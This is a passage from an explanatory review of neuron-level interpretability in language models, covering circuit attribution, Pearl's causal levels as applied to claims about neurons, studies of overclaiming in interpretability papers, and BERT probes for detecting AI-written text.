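The circuits came close to perfect scores with about 200 neurons, roughly as few units as circuits built from SAE features. Two choices made this possible. First, Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the dimensions of the MLP's output, each of which is a sum over all the neurons, and the change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used an attribution method called RelP (relevance patching), which holds the attention weights, normalisation scales and gating factors at their values for the current input, making the network linear, and then computes the gradient.

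They also estimated how strongly each neuron affects each later neuron. The circuit was still more than 80% faithful with about 100,000 connections, 10% of the candidates. This provides some of the evidence that activation records lack, because each neuron in the circuit has an estimated path to the output.

For a harder case, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Attribution identified 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six clusters, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of another state, as expected from its label.

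The "state" cluster was the exception. Its six neurons had high attribution scores and descriptions that fitted the question, but changing their activations didn't change the model's top answer. Their effects may have been too small, or other neurons may have supplied the same information. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that this cluster would behave differently from the other five.

At the other extreme, a single neuron, described as firing on "is" when the text refers to state capitals, had a large effect across 50 questions of this kind. By changing its activation, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

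### How consistent and specific the circuits are

A circuit can be faithful and complete on average and still not explain well how the model does a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter from one example to the next. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

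They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with neurons and once with components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP layers. They used two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between two contrasting inputs.

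| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but barely specific, largely because the same MLP layers appeared in all of them. The neuron circuits were specific, but very few neurons recurred across examples. Circuits of SAE features in one model had the same problem, since they were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

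Many neurons recur despite the low consistency. These models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so 10% is at least 22,900, and 4% of that is over 900 neurons that recur in at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani removed these recurring neurons to measure specificity, and this clearly impaired the models' performance. We should also expect variation within a task like addition, because neurons that respond to numbers in a certain range will matter only for some sums. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found may recur more reliably because most of them concern much narrower behaviour, such as what follows "an".

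But the results limit what we can infer from a circuit about any one neuron. If the year neuron appeared in the circuit for "(Novak, 1987", it might not appear in the circuit for another citation. Even neurons that recur across circuits may not matter. In a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something, removing the recurring neurons did not change its accuracy.

Which neurons a circuit includes also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. If the circuits were equally large, they would share about 28% of their neurons. Yet removing either method's circuit for a task harmed performance on that task much more than removing another task's circuit did. Different sets of neurons can evidently matter to the same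 predictions, so the year neuron could have a role even if it were missing from one method's circuit.

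## Which claims need causal evidence, and how often papers supply it

A record of activations is enough to support the claim "this neuron fires on years", without ablations or patching. Problems arise when a paper claims more than its method can show. In 2026, two groups of researchers used standards from causal inference to check published papers for such claims.

### Three levels of claim

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Typical claims about a neuron occur at all three levels.

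| Level | Kind of question | Sentence about a neuron | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing one thing tell us about another? | "It fires on years" | Activations recorded over a body of text |
| Intervention | What happens if we change something? | "It raises the probability of a year" | Runs in which we change the activation |
| Counterfactual | Would this outcome have been different if something else had been? | "It is why the model wrote 1987 here" | A rerun of the same passage with only the activation changed |

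In Pearl's causal hierarchy, we can answer a question only with information from its own level or a higher one, however much lower-level data we have. Pearl writes $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ when we observe $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for its probability when we make $x$ happen. Observing $x$ can make $y$ more likely even when making $x$ happen makes $y$ less likely. For example, the GPT-2 neurons that suppress years are far more active when the next token is a year, so seeing one fire should raise our estimate that a year comes next, but making one fire lowers the probability that the model gives to a year.

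Counterfactual claims are usually the hardest to test. As Pearl points out, we can't go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have done without it. With a language model, we can do almost exactly that by running the same passage again with one activation changed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore treats counterfactuals as easy to obtain in neural networks.

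The claim that a neuron is why the model wrote "1987" here is stronger than the claim that it raises the probability of "1987". Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so testing the stronger claim requires rerunning the model with the neuron silenced and the same random draw. Suppose the model writes "1987" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6, and silencing the neuron lowers this threshold to 0.5. The model would have written something else only if the number was between 0.5 and 0.6, which is one in six of the cases where it wrote "1987".

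Redundancy also makes "is why" claims harder to test. In a standard example Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, by removing their activation where they are active and adding it where they are not. In 2024, Mueller knew of no proven case like the two rocks in a large language model, and noted that causes in a network usually add up, so that each has some measurable effect. The six neurons that act after "an" come close, since two different pairs of them can preserve most of the prediction.

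We also can't always infer an effect by combining two others. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, if the year neuron activates a later neuron that promotes closing brackets, the year neuron doesn't necessarily make brackets more likely. It might also trigger something that cancels the later neuron's effect.

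### Wording and evidence in 50 papers

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of 186 claims, drawn from 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, with the methods used to support them. It gives each claim two levels on Pearl's scale, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording implied. The gap is the number of levels by which the wording exceeds the method, or zero if it doesn't.

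Recording activations and training probes counted as association, ablation and patching as intervention, and tests of whether a component is necessary or unique as counterfactual. Claims were classified on the same three levels by their wording. "Fires when" counted as association, "influences" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A paper that trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something therefore had a gap of two levels between its method and its claim.

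Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the levels, using written rules and five worked examples, while the researchers supervised. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of the claims, mostly because the model had recorded the wrong place in the paper.

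One claim had no method to classify. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their method supported, 76 by one level and 23 by two. This was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

Most of these papers supplied causal evidence, since about four fifths of the claims rested on interventions. Where the wording went beyond the evidence, it was usually because a paper described a patching result with a phrase such as "the circuit", which suggests that no other set of components could do the same job. Only 36 claims rested on association alone, which is also the kind of evidence an activation pattern provides for a neuron's role, and 23 of those were worded at the highest level.

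Whether these 23 claims are overstatements depends largely on what "encodes" means, because the typical claim uses that word to describe a probing result. If it means only that an observer can read the information from the activations, as defined earlier, then a probe is enough to support the claim. Joshi and colleagues classify the word inconsistently. Their rules for the study put "encodes" on the highest level, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

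The overall figure also depends on which gaps are counted and who classifies the claims. It fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues excluded 12 gaps that came only from conventional verbs or from "the". The seven models' own figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of the claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the supervised session. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Their agreement on wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even this may overstate how reliable the classifications are, because the models learned from much of the same literature and may share its habits.

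Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods rather than at random, so their figure isn't an estimate for the whole field. They stress that a gap reflects how a reader might interpret a claim, not whether the finding is wrong. Several groups have replicated the results of one paper whose claims had gaps. Still, of the seven models, the one that flagged the fewest gaps flagged them in a third of the claims.

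### What an intervention has to assume

An intervention supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, called identification assumptions. Suppose we patch the year neuron and a closing bracket becomes more likely. To conclude that the model normally uses the neuron to predict closing brackets, we have to assume, for example, that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to a simpler causal model. None had a section on its assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Three examined to some extent how their conclusions would change if an assumption were wrong, but none ran a test that could have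 shown an assumption to be false.

Most of the papers relied instead on what Lin and Liu call validation metrics, such as the faithfulness of a circuit or how well a feature matches a single concept. Five papers treated such a score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true for the claim to hold, and three did so with caveats. The two that distinguished such scores from support for a causal claim were both critiques of existing methods. Even a very faithful circuit may produce its result differently from the intact model.

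Lin and Liu selected these ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. At least one of Lin and Liu's descriptions is also misleading. Huang and colleagues patched groups of neurons, up to a whole layer, but Lin and Liu describe them as ablating single neurons in GPT-2 XL and assuming that single neurons were the right units to test.

Lin and Liu then had two people classify 30 papers. Depending on the rule for settling disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation metric in place of stated assumptions. All of the sparse autoencoder papers did this, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did under the stricter rule. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches have made researchers who use activation patching more careful.

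They also report that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes from the original ten papers. The coders' agreement was also low, at 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it relied on a metric instead, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement.

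Lin and Liu propose that authors should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the result would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it.
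5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the year neuron, the answer to the last point might be that we would know only that it fires on years. The idea comes from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can dispute them. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this. The case for the norm doesn't depend on their counts, because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. A paper that only describes when neurons fire can meet the norm by saying so in its abstract.

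### When a correlation is enough

Some uses of a neuron don't require it to have a role in the model. If we only want to find years in a text, the year neuron whose output weights we set to zero would work as well as the original, because it doesn't matter what later layers do with its output. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability in general, which judges methods by their results on carefully chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task may not carry over to the real goal, but they also accept claims of association that are presented as such. One of their two examples of good wording is a paper on using probes to monitor a deployed system.

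A correlation can also suggest which neurons to test, as it did with the core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied.

Detecting AI-written text needs only correlation. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for signs of such text inside BERT without changing its weights. They saved the 768 numbers that each of BERT's 12 layers computes for the marker BERT places at the start of a text, which gave 9,216 numbers per text. The researchers call these numbers neurons, but they are entries in the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

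They used texts by people and six language models, and trained a separate linear probe for each model. Probes that used all 9,216 numbers were right 90.5% to 98.8% of the time, and probes that used only the 45 to 62 most consistently useful numbers for each model were right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time. This is evidence of association, which is the right kind of evidence for a detector.

Blicharz and Grunwald also ran tests that look like the ablation and patching experiments described earlier. Replacing the selected numbers with their averages lowered the full probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six models and by 1.06 points for the other. When they copied the selected numbers from an AI text into the record of a human text, the probe's classification changed to "AI" in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as when they copied randomly chosen numbers.

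These tests concern the probe and not BERT's own predictions. If $z_i$ are the saved numbers and $\beta_i$ the probe's weights, the probe's score is a constant plus $\sum_i \beta_i z_i$. Changing a selected set $S$ of the numbers therefore changes the score by

$$\Delta s = \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \, \Delta z_i ,$$

which doesn't depend on what BERT does with them. Blicharz and Grunwald changed the numbers after BERT had finished running. If they had changed one at layer 3 during the run, those at layers 4 to 12 could have changed too, but in their tests these stayed as they were. They didn't measure whether the selected numbers affect the words that BERT fills in. They found that the numbers are causally relevant, but only to a classifier that they had trained to read them.

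A detector that works on one kind of text may fail on another, because the same activations can occur with different features of the text. It can also become less reliable because the feature it detects is rarer, even if the neuron fires on the same share of tokens with the feature and of tokens without it. The invented year neuron from earlier fires on 95% of years and 2% of other tokens. In a history book where 5% of tokens are years, 71% of its firings are on years. In a novel where only 0.05% of tokens are years, about 2% of its firings are.

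To test their detector on unfamiliar text, Blicharz and Grunwald left out one family of models at a time, selected the numbers and trained the probe on the other families, then tested it on the one left out. Accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 93.7%, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for a probe that used all 9,216 numbers. All the AI texts came from models released in 2023 or earlier, so results on text from current models could be worse. They didn't test texts reworded to avoid detection. Pearl explains that such failures are hard to foresee from correlations alone because, when conditions change, associations don't show which underlying mechanism has changed.

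Further training can also break a detector, because it changes the model's weights. Mueller warns that a sparse autoencoder may not carry over to a model that developers have substantially tuned or edited, and the same could happen to a threshold on a single neuron. A neuron with no role in prediction is especially at risk, because changes in earlier layers could stop it from firing on years without making the model's predictions worse, so training would not correct the change.
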